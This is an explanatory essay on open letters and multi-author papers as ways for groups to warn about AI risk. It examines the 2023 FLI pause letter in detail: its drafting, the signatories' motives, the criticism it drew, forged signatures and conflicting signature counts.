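# Open letters and co-authored papers as ways for groups to warn about AI risk

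## What signing a letter and co-authoring a paper commit a person to

Since 2023, researchers, company staff and public figures worried about the risks of artificial intelligence have often warned publicly as a group, mainly through open letters and coalition papers. An open letter is a public text addressed to governments, companies or the public, and most of its signatories did not write it. If the drafters cut it to a sentence or a few sentences, with little or no argument, it becomes a statement. A coalition paper is written by many authors from different institutions, who give their reasons and then recommend policy. It may be published as an institute's report, a journal article or a preprint, which is a research paper released before or without peer review. Either form can ask a specific body to take a specific action. Many of these requests since 2023 concern frontier AI, the most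 capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Both forms predate the current wave of warnings about AI. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California. Participants agreed on 23 principles for AI research, which FLI published as an open letter. According to the *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* article on Kris Yotam's wiki, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people signed it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), an early coalition paper with 26 authors from universities, think tanks and companies, forecast how attackers might use AI within about five years and made four recommendations.

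### Who writes the text

A small group usually drafts an open letter. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. According to *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI staff wrote the text in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused NGOs, and the other signatories learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) write in *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, that FLI personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before publication. Organisers can then open signing to everyone through a web form. People who join at either stage can sign or decline, but they cannot change the wording.

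Some statements are drafted with wider consultation. According to *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the organisers condensed existing reports and opinions into a list, then surveyed the attendees and revised the list before the meeting. At the meeting, small groups criticised the principles and sometimes wrote competing versions. A final survey measured support for each version, and FLI kept only principles that at least 90% of the participants backed. The consultation covered only the attendees, a little over a hundred people. The thousands who signed later were given a finished text, as were most signatories of the pause letter.

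A coalition paper takes more steps and more time than an open letter. Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, then at research institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, chaired a two-day workshop in February 2017 under Chatham House rules, which let participants use what they heard without attributing it to anyone. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable, to focus the writing. A draft then went to all the attendees and other specialists for comment. The report came out a year after the workshop and listed its authors in order of contribution.

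To post a co-authored paper on arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science, a submitter needs the consent of every co-author. Volunteer moderators then check its topic and scholarly standards but do not referee it. In *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv announced that its computer science category would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. The Decoder attributes the change to a flood of such papers, many of them AI-generated. A coalition paper that mostly argues for a policy would probably count as a position paper, so a group in a hurry may now have to wait for referees or publish through an institute.

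### What a name vouches for

Signing an open letter means agreeing with it on balance. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but that on average its sentiment matched his own. Some other early signatories disagreed with much more of the letter than he did. FLI openly acknowledged that not all signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent".

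People who sign the same statement can have different views of it. One of the Asilomar principles warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI capabilities. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, supported it because he thought safety work should assume the worst case, as cryptographers do. Dan Weld of the University of Washington also agreed with it, but it bothered him. He took it to suggest that superhuman general AI was close, and he thought that idea distracted from job losses and from terrorists misusing AI. The Future of Life Institute published both comments, but a list of names alone would not show this difference.

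An author takes on more. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, in ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, sets four conditions and requires all of them. An author must

- have contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to its data;
- have drafted the text or reviewed it critically;
- have approved the final version;
- agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

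This norm is for medical journals and does not bind people who write preprints about AI policy. But arXiv has a similar rule, under which everyone who signs as an author takes full responsibility for the contents. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors who submit unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that do not exist, risk a year's suspension, and that arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible if they consented to the submission. A person who signs a letter with a mistake in it faces no comparable penalty.

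Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told the magazine that outsiders have sometimes added a whole research collaboration to a paper without telling its members. So an author list, like a list of signatories, can include people who never agreed to be on it.

An author can take responsibility for a paper without fully agreeing with it, for example by standing behind its accuracy while thinking one of its recommendations unwise. ICMJE asks authors to be able to identify which colleague is responsible for which part, which presupposes that they divide the work. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had 26 authors, including employees of a computer security company, a civil liberties group and OpenAI, and it seems unlikely that each of them could have defended every page. Some coalition papers include a disclaimer that an author does not necessarily agree with every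 claim.

Brundage and colleagues printed a similar note that workshop participants did not necessarily endorse all the findings. They also listed the 36 participants, 20 of whom are not listed as authors. Readers can therefore see who took part without becoming an author, but not why. Some may have disagreed, and others may not have written anything.

### The case for each form, and the usual objection

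The most obvious advantage of a letter is speed. The pause letter took weeks of private invitations, while writing up the Oxford workshop took a year. In July 2026 the software developer Simon Willison followed an even faster exchange. A group of signatories published a letter in favour of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Anthropic, which had not signed, published its own position three days later, and on 28 July employees of the leading AI companies released a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A long argued paper could hardly have been written in time to join this exchange.

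A letter can also create common knowledge, meaning that people hold a view, know that others hold it, and know that the others know this. Suppose an engineer privately thinks that the companies may one day need to coordinate on a slower pace, and suspects that many colleagues agree. Each of them still has reason to keep quiet, because each may be the only one who thinks so. A public list of names lets them all see who agrees, and know that the others can see it too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

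The other attraction of a letter is that a broad range of people can sign it, but drafters have to limit what it says to make that possible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) admired how the staff statement's drafters handled this trade-off. They asked for preparations for a possible slowdown without calling for one now, and they did not spell out the full scale of the danger, so people with quite different views of the risk could sign.

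AISafety.info's *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, an overview of the main texts, shows the same trade-off across several years. A letter's wording strongly affects who signs it. Leaders of AI companies backed the Asilomar principles, as did Yann LeCun, a prominent researcher who is sceptical of existential risk. Elon Musk signed the 2023 pause letter, but few other leaders of major AI companies did. Two months later, heads of leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that called for no restrictions. By October 2025, no leader of a major AI company had signed a statement that demanded a prohibition on superintelligence.

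A paper has an advantage over a one-sentence statement because it gives readers much more reasoning to test. For example, Brundage and colleagues argued that AI would reduce the labour needed for spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to a particular victim), and that this would lead to more attackers and more targets. They considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. A critic can dispute one step in that argument and accept the others, and anyone can later compare the forecast with events.

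A paper also has room for recommendations detailed enough for officials to copy. The 2018 report makes four fairly general recommendations: policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, researchers should consider possible misuse when setting priorities, the field should adopt good practices from areas such as computer security, and more kinds of people should join the discussion. It also makes more concrete proposals, such as rules for disclosing flaws in AI systems to the affected parties before publishing them.

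Short texts also have an advantage, because a legislator's staff can paste a list of one-sentence principles into a resolution, but not sixty pages of analysis. A 2023 California resolution, recorded in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies as *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), lists the 23 principles. The bill-tracking site LegiScan shows the same passage in the resolution as introduced.

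Critics object that letters appeal to numbers, when the number of people who believe something is not an argument for it and the other side can collect names too. In July 2023 BCS, the British chartered institute for IT, wrote and circulated a counter-letter whose signatories, as Fortune (2023) reported, strongly disagreed with the doomsday predictions of Musk and of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Defenders of letters can reply that a minister who cannot judge a technical dispute has good reason to ask what the experts think. That reply is sound, but it means the identity of the signatories matters far more than their number. Fewer than a third of the signatories of the Asilomar principles, for example, were AI or robotics researchers.

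One complaint about papers is that few people read them. The 2018 report doesn't reach its conclusion until page 64. Its executive summary puts the recommendations near the front, as long reports usually do, but a reader who stops there takes the reasons on trust, much as the reader of a letter does. People don't always finish short texts either. One early signatory of the pause letter admitted to Struckman and Kupiec that they "didn't read it all".

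### What a count of names can show

The number of signatures on a letter equals the number of people the invitation reached, multiplied by the share of them who agreed with the text and the share of those who agreed who then signed. Only the total becomes public, so readers can't tell from it whether most of the people invited agreed or only a few did. If a letter has 1,000 signatures and half of the people who agreed with it signed, then 2,000 people agreed. That is 80% of the people invited if the invitation reached 2,500, but 4% if it reached 50,000.

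Organisers could settle much of this by publishing how many people they asked and how many declined, but they usually do not. In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute reported that more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors had signed the pause letter, but not how many people it had invited. Struckman and Kupiec, in a student paper about the letter, reported that they emailed 143 early signatories and heard from 37, or 26%, and they warned readers about the resulting bias. When a letter is open only to the staff of particular companies, the companies' headcounts show roughly how many people could have signed.

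Signatures are also not independent judgements, because organisers tend to approach well-known people first and later visitors see those names when they decide. Struckman and Kupiec attribute the pause letter's fame to the credibility that experts' signatures gave it. If some later signatories relied on that credibility, their signatures partly reflect the experts' opinion and add less evidence than those of the same number of people who had made up their minds separately. The people FLI approached in private, before any list was public, may have been less influenced by other signatories.

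Signing an open letter takes a minute and commits the signatory to no further work, so a signature could reflect either strong conviction or mild sympathy. It is stronger evidence of conviction when signing is risky, for example when an employee signs a letter that their employer opposes.

Published counts of the pause letter's signatures differ. Struckman and Kupiec, writing within two months of the letter, reported over 50,000, while a list of open letters on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) website showed 31,810 in early 2026. FLI filters out spam and duplicate signatures, which may account for some of the gap.

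Author lists have similar weaknesses. The 2018 report lists 26 authors, eleven of whom worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford or the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, two of the institutes that organised the workshop. Counting the names as 26 separate endorsements would overstate how widely the view had spread. A paper differs in that it also contains an argument, which readers can assess without considering the names.

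### Comparing one appeal with another

Since the number of names settles so little, a fair comparison between appeals needs other questions. What do the writers ask for? Whom do they ask? What reasons do they give? Who drafted the text, and who only signed it? And what uptake did it have, meaning what use did other people make of it? Uptake comes in four grades, from the weakest to the strongest:

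- **Mention:** someone refers to the text.
- **Quotation:** someone reproduces its words.
- **Citation in an official document:** a government, legislature or international body refers to it in a document of its own.
- **Adoption of a recommendation:** the body that received the ask, or another with the power to act, does what the writers requested.

The grades are easy to confuse. The California resolution quotes the Asilomar principles, many of which concern how developers should behave, but quoting them does not change any developer's conduct. Organisers' accounts of their own influence need similar care. FLI wrote in March 2023 that UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had "leveraged our letter" to press member states for faster progress on its AI ethics principles. Those principles predated the letter, so even on FLI's account UNESCO was using the letter to promote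 its own recommendations, which did not include the six-month pause.

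## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute dated its letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute had circulated the text under embargo, but someone shared it on social media too early, and news outlets had the story by the morning of 29 March. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories that day, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture.

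### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for an immediate pause of at least six months at all AI labs. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs could continue other AI research, and FLI later explained that companies could also keep selling systems they had already released.

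The drafters' main argument for a pause was that labs were racing to build systems that nobody, including the builders, could understand, predict or reliably control. They added that these systems were starting to match people at general tasks. They asked whether society should let machines fill its information channels with propaganda, automate all jobs, including the ones people enjoy, or build nonhuman minds that might one day replace us, and whether it should risk losing control of civilisation. They argued that "unelected tech leaders" should not make these decisions.

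The letter also proposed that developers build powerful systems only when they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, with stronger grounds for that confidence when the possible effects are larger. This would put the burden of proof on the developer. The letter quoted OpenAI, which had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increase their computing power. The letter replied, "That point is now." Quoting OpenAI was shrewd because it left the company to argue only about the timing.

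Most of the letter's evidence is in its footnotes. To support the claim that research had shown profound risks, the drafters listed twelve books and papers, from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to a study of which jobs language models might affect. To show that the labs agreed, they cited press articles about Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They also wrote that society had paused other dangerous technologies, naming human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous) and eugenics. They did not explain how those pauses came about or who enforced them.

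During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit how labs followed them. Meanwhile developers would work with policymakers on a longer list of measures:

- regulators dedicated to AI;
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
- watermarking and similar methods for telling real media from synthetic media and for tracing leaked models;
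- auditing and certification;
- legal liability for harm that AI causes;
- public funding for technical safety research;
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption, especially to democracy.

Each item in the letter gets a phrase at most. The Future of Life Institute published a separate paper of recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*, on 12 April, after much of the argument about the letter had taken place.

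### Whether the labs could have complied

FLI said its request concerned only a very small pool of companies. That made an agreement easier to imagine, but most of the people who could have made one did not sign. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that some Google DeepMind and Microsoft staff had signed, but nobody from OpenAI had. The DeepMind signatories FLI listed as prominent were research scientists, who do not decide what their company trains. Mostaque, another signatory, did run a company, but he wrote on Twitter that he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea.

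A company that stopped alone would lose ground to the others. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who signed, told Struckman and Kupiec that the companies had no interest in destroying the world, but that a pause was unlikely, partly because none of them trusted the rest to stop too. The Future of Life Institute replied in its FAQs that it believed the labs would themselves like a pause and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. That is plausible for a handful of companies if each can check on the others, but the letter contains no method for checking. The obvious method is to track large pools of computing power, which the letter lists among its longer-term policies, so the labs would have had to stop before anyone could verify that they had.

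It was also unclear which systems AI labs would have had to stop training. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that nobody could tell which ones counted as "more powerful than GPT-4", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. FLI answered that most researchers treat the total computation used in a training run as a good proxy for a system's power, so the pause could apply to runs above some threshold. An advantage of using computation is that a company can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

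But FLI did not name a threshold for training computation, and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which the letter cites, does not give the amount used to train it, so outsiders could not have known where the line was. Computation is also an imperfect proxy for capability, since better data or training methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount. The FAQs add to the confusion by describing the request as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", since a model's size is different from both its capability and the computation used to train it.

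The letter called for using the six months to develop protocols that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote claimed ample legal precedent for this standard, but its example was a set of principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Those principles set a much weaker requirement, that AI systems pose no unreasonable safety risk. Nobody had protocols that met the letter's standard in 2023, and a signatory who doubted that anyone could write them in six months was in effect asking for a much longer pause.

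Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and the best-known scientist to sign, described the purpose of the pause differently. He told reporters on 29 March that governments and other oversight bodies needed the time to understand, audit and verify AI systems. FLI admitted that its wider measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped that the companies would use the pause to coordinate, and that the proposal would help build the political will for those measures.

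Other critics thought a pause would help the wrong people. BCS, which circulated the counter-letter that July, told Fortune it had considered the request unrealistic and a gift to bad actors. FLI replied that the pause would affect only the largest training runs and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. This reply works for a pause of exactly six months but gets weaker the longer the pause lasts. The letter asked for "at least" six months, and by FLI's own account the work would take longer.

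Some people thought the letter asked for too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued in *Time* magazine that week for an indefinite moratorium. *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, by thezvi, collects Yudkowsky's article and dozens of other reactions, including some from people who expected the letter to do harm and others who expected it to have no effect.

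FLI's best evidence that a pause was possible came from biology. In the 1970s, scientists worried about safety halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1975 they met government experts at Asilomar to prohibit certain experiments and write rules for the others. The research then resumed and biotechnology flourished. This shows that a field can stop, write rules and start again, but the biologists were halting their own experiments, whereas most signatories of the pause letter were asking people at fiercely competing companies to stop.

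### Why people signed it

Struckman and Kupiec wanted to know what the letter's early signatories believed. In April and May 2023 they sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They were students at MIT and thought a message from a fellow MIT address was more likely to arrive. They asked each person for a half-hour interview and offered two online questionnaires to those without the time. Of the 37 people who contributed, 21 gave interviews. The respondents came from five continents and included retired academics, working researchers, law professors and chief executives.

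Struckman and Kupiec pointed out that their sample was small and left out everyone who had refused to sign, including people who wanted more caution but disliked FLI's solution. The paper had not been peer-reviewed. All the interviewees had read and approved how it presented them, which guards against misquotation but also gave them a chance to soften what they had said.

The questionnaires asked people to rate ten statements from 1 to 5. The students asked separately whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen. They also asked whether the letter reflected the respondent's own thoughts and whether signatories were largely united in their view of AI. The paper presents the ratings as bar charts. At most 37 people answered, so one or two of them could change the shape of a chart. The interviews are therefore more informative.

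Almost nobody who signed had much hope of a pause. Alessandro Perilli, who ran a small research firm, didn't believe that any signatory expected one. Some people did like the idea. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be wise to step back and give everybody a chance to breathe. Others disliked the text itself. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line".

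People signed the letter to send a message, which some of them meant for AI developers. Reiner thought the letter made caution easier for companies to justify, because an executive who wanted to slow down could now point to a thousand experts. Perilli doubted this would work. He thought people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match humans at almost any task, would not let ethicists stop them.

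Other signatories focused on regulators. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist in Bristol, said that regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Signatories in the sample disagreed about how much to expect from governments. Phillip Isola of MIT was encouraged by how fast the Biden administration was moving, while John Edwards of Aston Business School thought governments generally understood technology only as a source of tax revenue.

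Nearly everyone also hoped to change public opinion. Baeza-Yates expected the famous names to give the letter impact. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders agreed that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Joe Kwon, who worked on making models behave as expected, said he would be happy with the side effects even if the moratorium failed.

Most of the people in the study were not mainly worried about extinction. They talked about convincing falsehoods, fraud with cloned voices, people becoming emotionally attached to chatbots, and the growing power of a few companies. Most brought up job losses. Winfield was angry about how little companies paid the overseas workers who moderate disturbing content, and about the lack of psychological support for them. Only a few mentioned the environment. Several thought the industry was doing bad engineering.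 Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning (training systems by reward), said that a civil engineer with a new kind of bridge would not just build it and let the public try it.

Everyone agreed that AI was developing too fast and that the market could not be left to manage it alone, but they agreed on little else. Perilli wanted OpenAI to let others scrutinise its data and training, but did not want it to stop what it was doing. Barto wanted strong regulation of industry but not of research. Vardi and Isola raised the idea of controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought nobody should build anything more powerful than GPT-4, because even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was too high.

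A politician who read the early signatures as a demand for a six-month pause would have misunderstood many of the signatories. They shared a belief that the pace of AI development was wrong. It is unknown whether the same is true of the tens of thousands who signed later. They joined after the headlines about a pause and may well have been keener on one.

### The dispute over harms and cited research

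Some of the angriest objections came from researchers whose work the letter cites. The first work it cites is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a peer-reviewed paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the risks of ever larger language models. On 31 March, the four published a response through Gebru's research institute, DAIR. They argued that regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices, because the harms of AI are already here and result from what people and companies choose to do (DAIR, 2023).

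Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and her co-authors agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, DP Tribune reported. In their view, talk of powerful digital minds makes people believe there is a sentient being behind the text and draws attention away from the companies that are concentrating power. Bender added on Twitter that the risks in their paper were about companies gaining power, systems that reproduce oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and to nature, and had never been about AI being too powerful.

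Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, who co-wrote another paper the letter cites, partly agreed with the letter but objected to how FLI had used her research. She had argued that AI already in use could worsen dangers such as nuclear war and climate change, and said it did not need to reach human-level intelligence to do so. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whom the letter also cites, supported its contents. He thought it sensible to prepare for events that seem unlikely but would be disastrous.

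Max Tegmark, FLI's president, replied that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. This is a fair rule, but it doesn't answer the objection. The sentence citing Gebru and her colleagues says that extensive research has shown profound risks from AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence", and they objected to that phrase. Their research was about language models without such intelligence, so by Tegmark's own rule FLI should not have cited it there.

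The wider argument was about which harms matter. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, published a reply on 29 March calling the letter misleading and saying it ignored real risks in favour of "sci-fi AI dangers". In criticism quoted by Vice, Narayanan called the letter's questions about replacing people "nonsense". He accepted that there were valid long-term concerns, but said people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms, including security flaws. He predicted that exaggerating what the models could do would lead companies to lock them down further, making security problems harder to fix.

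Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, wanted rules requiring companies to disclose more about their training data and what their models can do, and laws on where people may use those models. An academic whom Murray interviewed for the University of California had a similar view. He thought the real danger was that current models seem more reliable than they are, so people use them in critical settings where they will fail.

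Others objected to the letter's whole outlook. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* linked the letter to longtermism, the view that positively influencing the far future is a key moral priority. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies existential risk, told the magazine that longtermists had created the problem they were now worried about. Torres said that longtermists had promoted AGI as humanity's saviour, billionaires had believed them and companies had started building it, and now longtermists were alarmed by the speed.

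The Future of Life Institute denied that it was indifferent to present harms such as discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and environmental damage. It said it had supported work on the EU's AI Act and on the voluntary AI risk standards of the US agency NIST. In response to the charge of hype, it said that no natural law prevents AGI, that many leading scientists think it achievable, and that the consequences would be profound if they are right. It also pointed to dangers that do not depend on AGI, citing an experiment in which researchers showed that a model built to design medicines could design biochemical weapons.

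This defends FLI better than it defends the letter. Gebru had complained that the drafters called for a pause on systems beyond GPT-4 without addressing the many concerns about GPT-4 itself. She was right about the main request, because a pause on training would not have changed products already on sale. The letter's proposals on liability, auditing and watermarking could have helped, but they appear in one long sentence near the end, and few critics discussed them. The interviews show that many signatories shared the critics' worries, including those about low-paid data workers, misinformation and the power of a few firms. Those who signed and those who refused seem to have disagreed less about the harms than about whether FLI's letter was a good way to raise them.

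Critics also suspected Elon Musk's motives. The Musk Foundation was FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about 3.5 million euros, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Musk was also an external adviser to the institute, and he had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms. Tegmark called it "hilarious" that people thought Musk was trying to slow down his competitors, and said Musk had played no part in drafting the letter. No public evidence contradicts Tegmark about the drafting, but Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, within four months of signing.

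### What came of it

At the end of May, Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* noted that nobody had put a moratorium in place. No government imposed one later, and OpenAI and its rivals went on to train systems far more powerful than GPT-4.

FLI judged the letter by the reaction to it. In FAQs published on 31 March, it claimed to have given voice to "a huge undercurrent of concern" among researchers, business leaders and policymakers, and to have added to momentum that went well beyond its own efforts. It gave the example of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group that had asked the US Federal Trade Commission that week to stop new GPT releases. The group's president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the letter, so the complaint isn't evidence that FLI had persuaded anyone new. UNESCO, members of the European Parliament and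 members of the US Congress also responded, though none of them could stop a training run.

The signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed a few weeks later also mostly talked about attention. Perilli thought nothing else could have attracted so much attention from journalists and regulators. The two students concluded that the letter had helped make the risks of AI "almost as mainstream as AI itself", and they praised FLI for proposing something concrete because it gave people something to argue about. They are probably right about the attention, but a concrete demand was also easier to attack, and many critics argued about the six months and never discussed the policies.

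Only Reiner suggested that the letter had changed what the companies did. He thought they had slowed down, though he admitted it was impossible to know whether they would have rushed even faster without it.

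## False signatures and how names are checked

Some of the attention that the pause letter attracted went to its list of signatories, because several people on it had never signed.

### How false names got onto the pause letter

FLI collected signatures through a form on the letter's web page. In the first days, names seem to have appeared on the public list before anyone had confirmed that those people had signed. Brandon Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, an article for the technology publication Pirate Wires, that Sam Altman and Bill Gates were at the top of the list while the press embargo still applied. Altman's name was especially surprising because he appeared to be telling his own company to stop training its next model. Gorrell emailed the institute, and its vice-president, Anthony Aguirre, replied that both signatures were fake and that staff had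 removed them and "tightened our vetting process" as soon as they found out.

Even so, Altman's name came back after the embargo lifted and the letter spread on Twitter. The day after Aguirre's reply, the rapper Ja Rule seemed to be at the top of the list. Vice reported that impostors had also signed as Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun wrote on Twitter that he did not support the letter, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, which relied on Guardian reporting.

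Probably few readers believed that Xi had signed. Altman's signature was more plausible because the letter quoted his company. An engineer who saw his name might have signed because of it, though nobody knows how many did.

In its FAQs of 31 March, the Future of Life Institute blamed the false signatures on the letter's early leak, writing that people had "incorrectly and maliciously" added names before it was ready to publish widely. That explains the false names added before the launch, but not Ja Rule or Altman's second appearance, which came after the embargo. More likely, the form was still letting names through unchecked.

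FLI then kept collecting signatures but stopped displaying new ones. According to Gorrell, it posted a notice above the list that gave "high demand" as the reason and promised that staff had directly verified the signatures near the top. The FAQs also promised verification only for the names at the top. Krystal Hu of Reuters confirmed that Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque had signed, while Gorrell cited only the word of Max Tegmark, FLI's president, for Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

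The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says in a notice about verification that every published signature now goes through an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review. It labels a signature "verified" only if staff have been in direct contact with the person or the person has publicly declared that they signed. FLI also provides a contact address for anyone whose name appears in error.

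### What a check can catch

Vice's article mentioned fake signatories and signatories who "walked back their positions" in the same sentence, but these are different problems. A forged signature misrepresents someone who never agreed to anything, and an organiser can catch it by writing to the person. A signatory with reservations did agree, at least partly. Vice's examples included Mostaque, who had doubts about the six-month pause, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, who told Reuters that the letter wasn't perfect but "the spirit is right". Both qualified their support without withdrawing it, and an identity check would not have flagged them.

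Organisers can deal with reservations by letting signatories add comments. On the site of the July 2026 staff statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, only 76 of the 1,171 signatories left personal comments, and some of them wanted much more than the statement requested. The views of the other 1,095 remain unknown.

Some people also sign without reading the whole text, as one early signatory of the pause letter admitted to Struckman and Kupiec. That person would have passed every check FLI now makes. A shorter text helps more than a stricter signing form, because hardly anyone can sign a one-sentence statement without reading it.

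### Five totals for one letter

Published signature counts for the pause letter range from about 1,100 to more than 50,000. The lowest is the launch-day figure from *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023). Journalists kept using it long after it was out of date, including in Fortune in July 2023.

| Total | Who gave it | What it probably counted |
|---|---|---|
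| Over 1,100 | Kahn, 29 March 2023 | Names on the public list; FLI vouched only for those near the top |
| About 1,800 | Asia Business Daily, citing the Guardian, 1 April 2023 | Names on the public list, some of which had turned out to be false |
| Over 30,000 | Vice, soon after the launch | Signatures collected, most of them not yet on display |
| Over 50,000 | Struckman and Kupiec, spring 2023 | Possibly every entry sent through the form |
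| 31,810 | Future of Life Institute, August 2026 | Signatures left after FLI's email check, filters and staff review |

A few days of extra signing can't easily explain the gap between the Guardian's count of 1,800 signatures and Vice's 30,000. The two outlets more likely counted different things, because FLI was still accepting signatures after it had stopped showing them. FLI's own claim in the FAQs also suggests this. It said that more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed, which makes about 3,300 people unless some belonged to both groups, yet the Guardian reported a day later that the whole list had about 1,800 names. Either FLI was counting signatures that the public couldn't see, or someone mistook 1,800 signatories for 1,800 chief executives. If the signatures were hidden, outsiders could not have checked them, and the job titles may have been simply what people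 typed into the form.

If FLI's filters account for the whole gap between 50,000 and 31,810, they removed at least 18,000 entries, or more than a third. These were not necessarily all forgeries, because some people sign twice and others never click the link in a confirmation email. Struckman and Kupiec may also have had the wrong number.

The 31,810 figure is the best of the five because it is the only one with a published checking procedure. But the Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not say in its notice when the procedure began, or whether staff went back over the names from the first week. The total on its *FLI Open Letters* page was the same in May 2026 as in August, although the form was still open. Either almost nobody signs any more or FLI no longer updates the count.

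### How later organisers checked names

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its one-sentence statement on extinction two months after the pause letter. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the method of verifying signatures as "email confirmation or personal contact". The organisers were also selective about whom they listed. The *Statement on AI Risk* sorts nearly all signatories into "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures", so an impostor would have had to pass as someone the organisers could easily look up. These checks delayed the listing of some people who signed around the launch. Altman and Gates are both on this list, and unlike their signatures on the pause letter, these were genuine.

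Anyone could sign the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which demands a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. FLI's notice about verification covers its published signatures, but the total also includes 5,000 that, according to the statement's site, came from the same petition on the website of Ekō, an online campaigning organisation. On launch day a forum user, plex (2025), in a post also titled *Statement on Superintelligence*, suspected that Ekō's form made fewer checks. This was a guess, and the 5,000 were only 7% of the 71,390 signatures on the site in July 2026.

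The total number of signatories is a larger puzzle. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported more than 50,000 soon after the launch. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed 106,385 for the same statement in December 2025 and 134,015 by August 2026. The statement's own site showed a little over half the number on FLI's main site at about the same time. One counter may be out of date, or the two may include different groups of people. FLI is the contact for both sites, so a journalist could accurately attribute either figure to the organiser.

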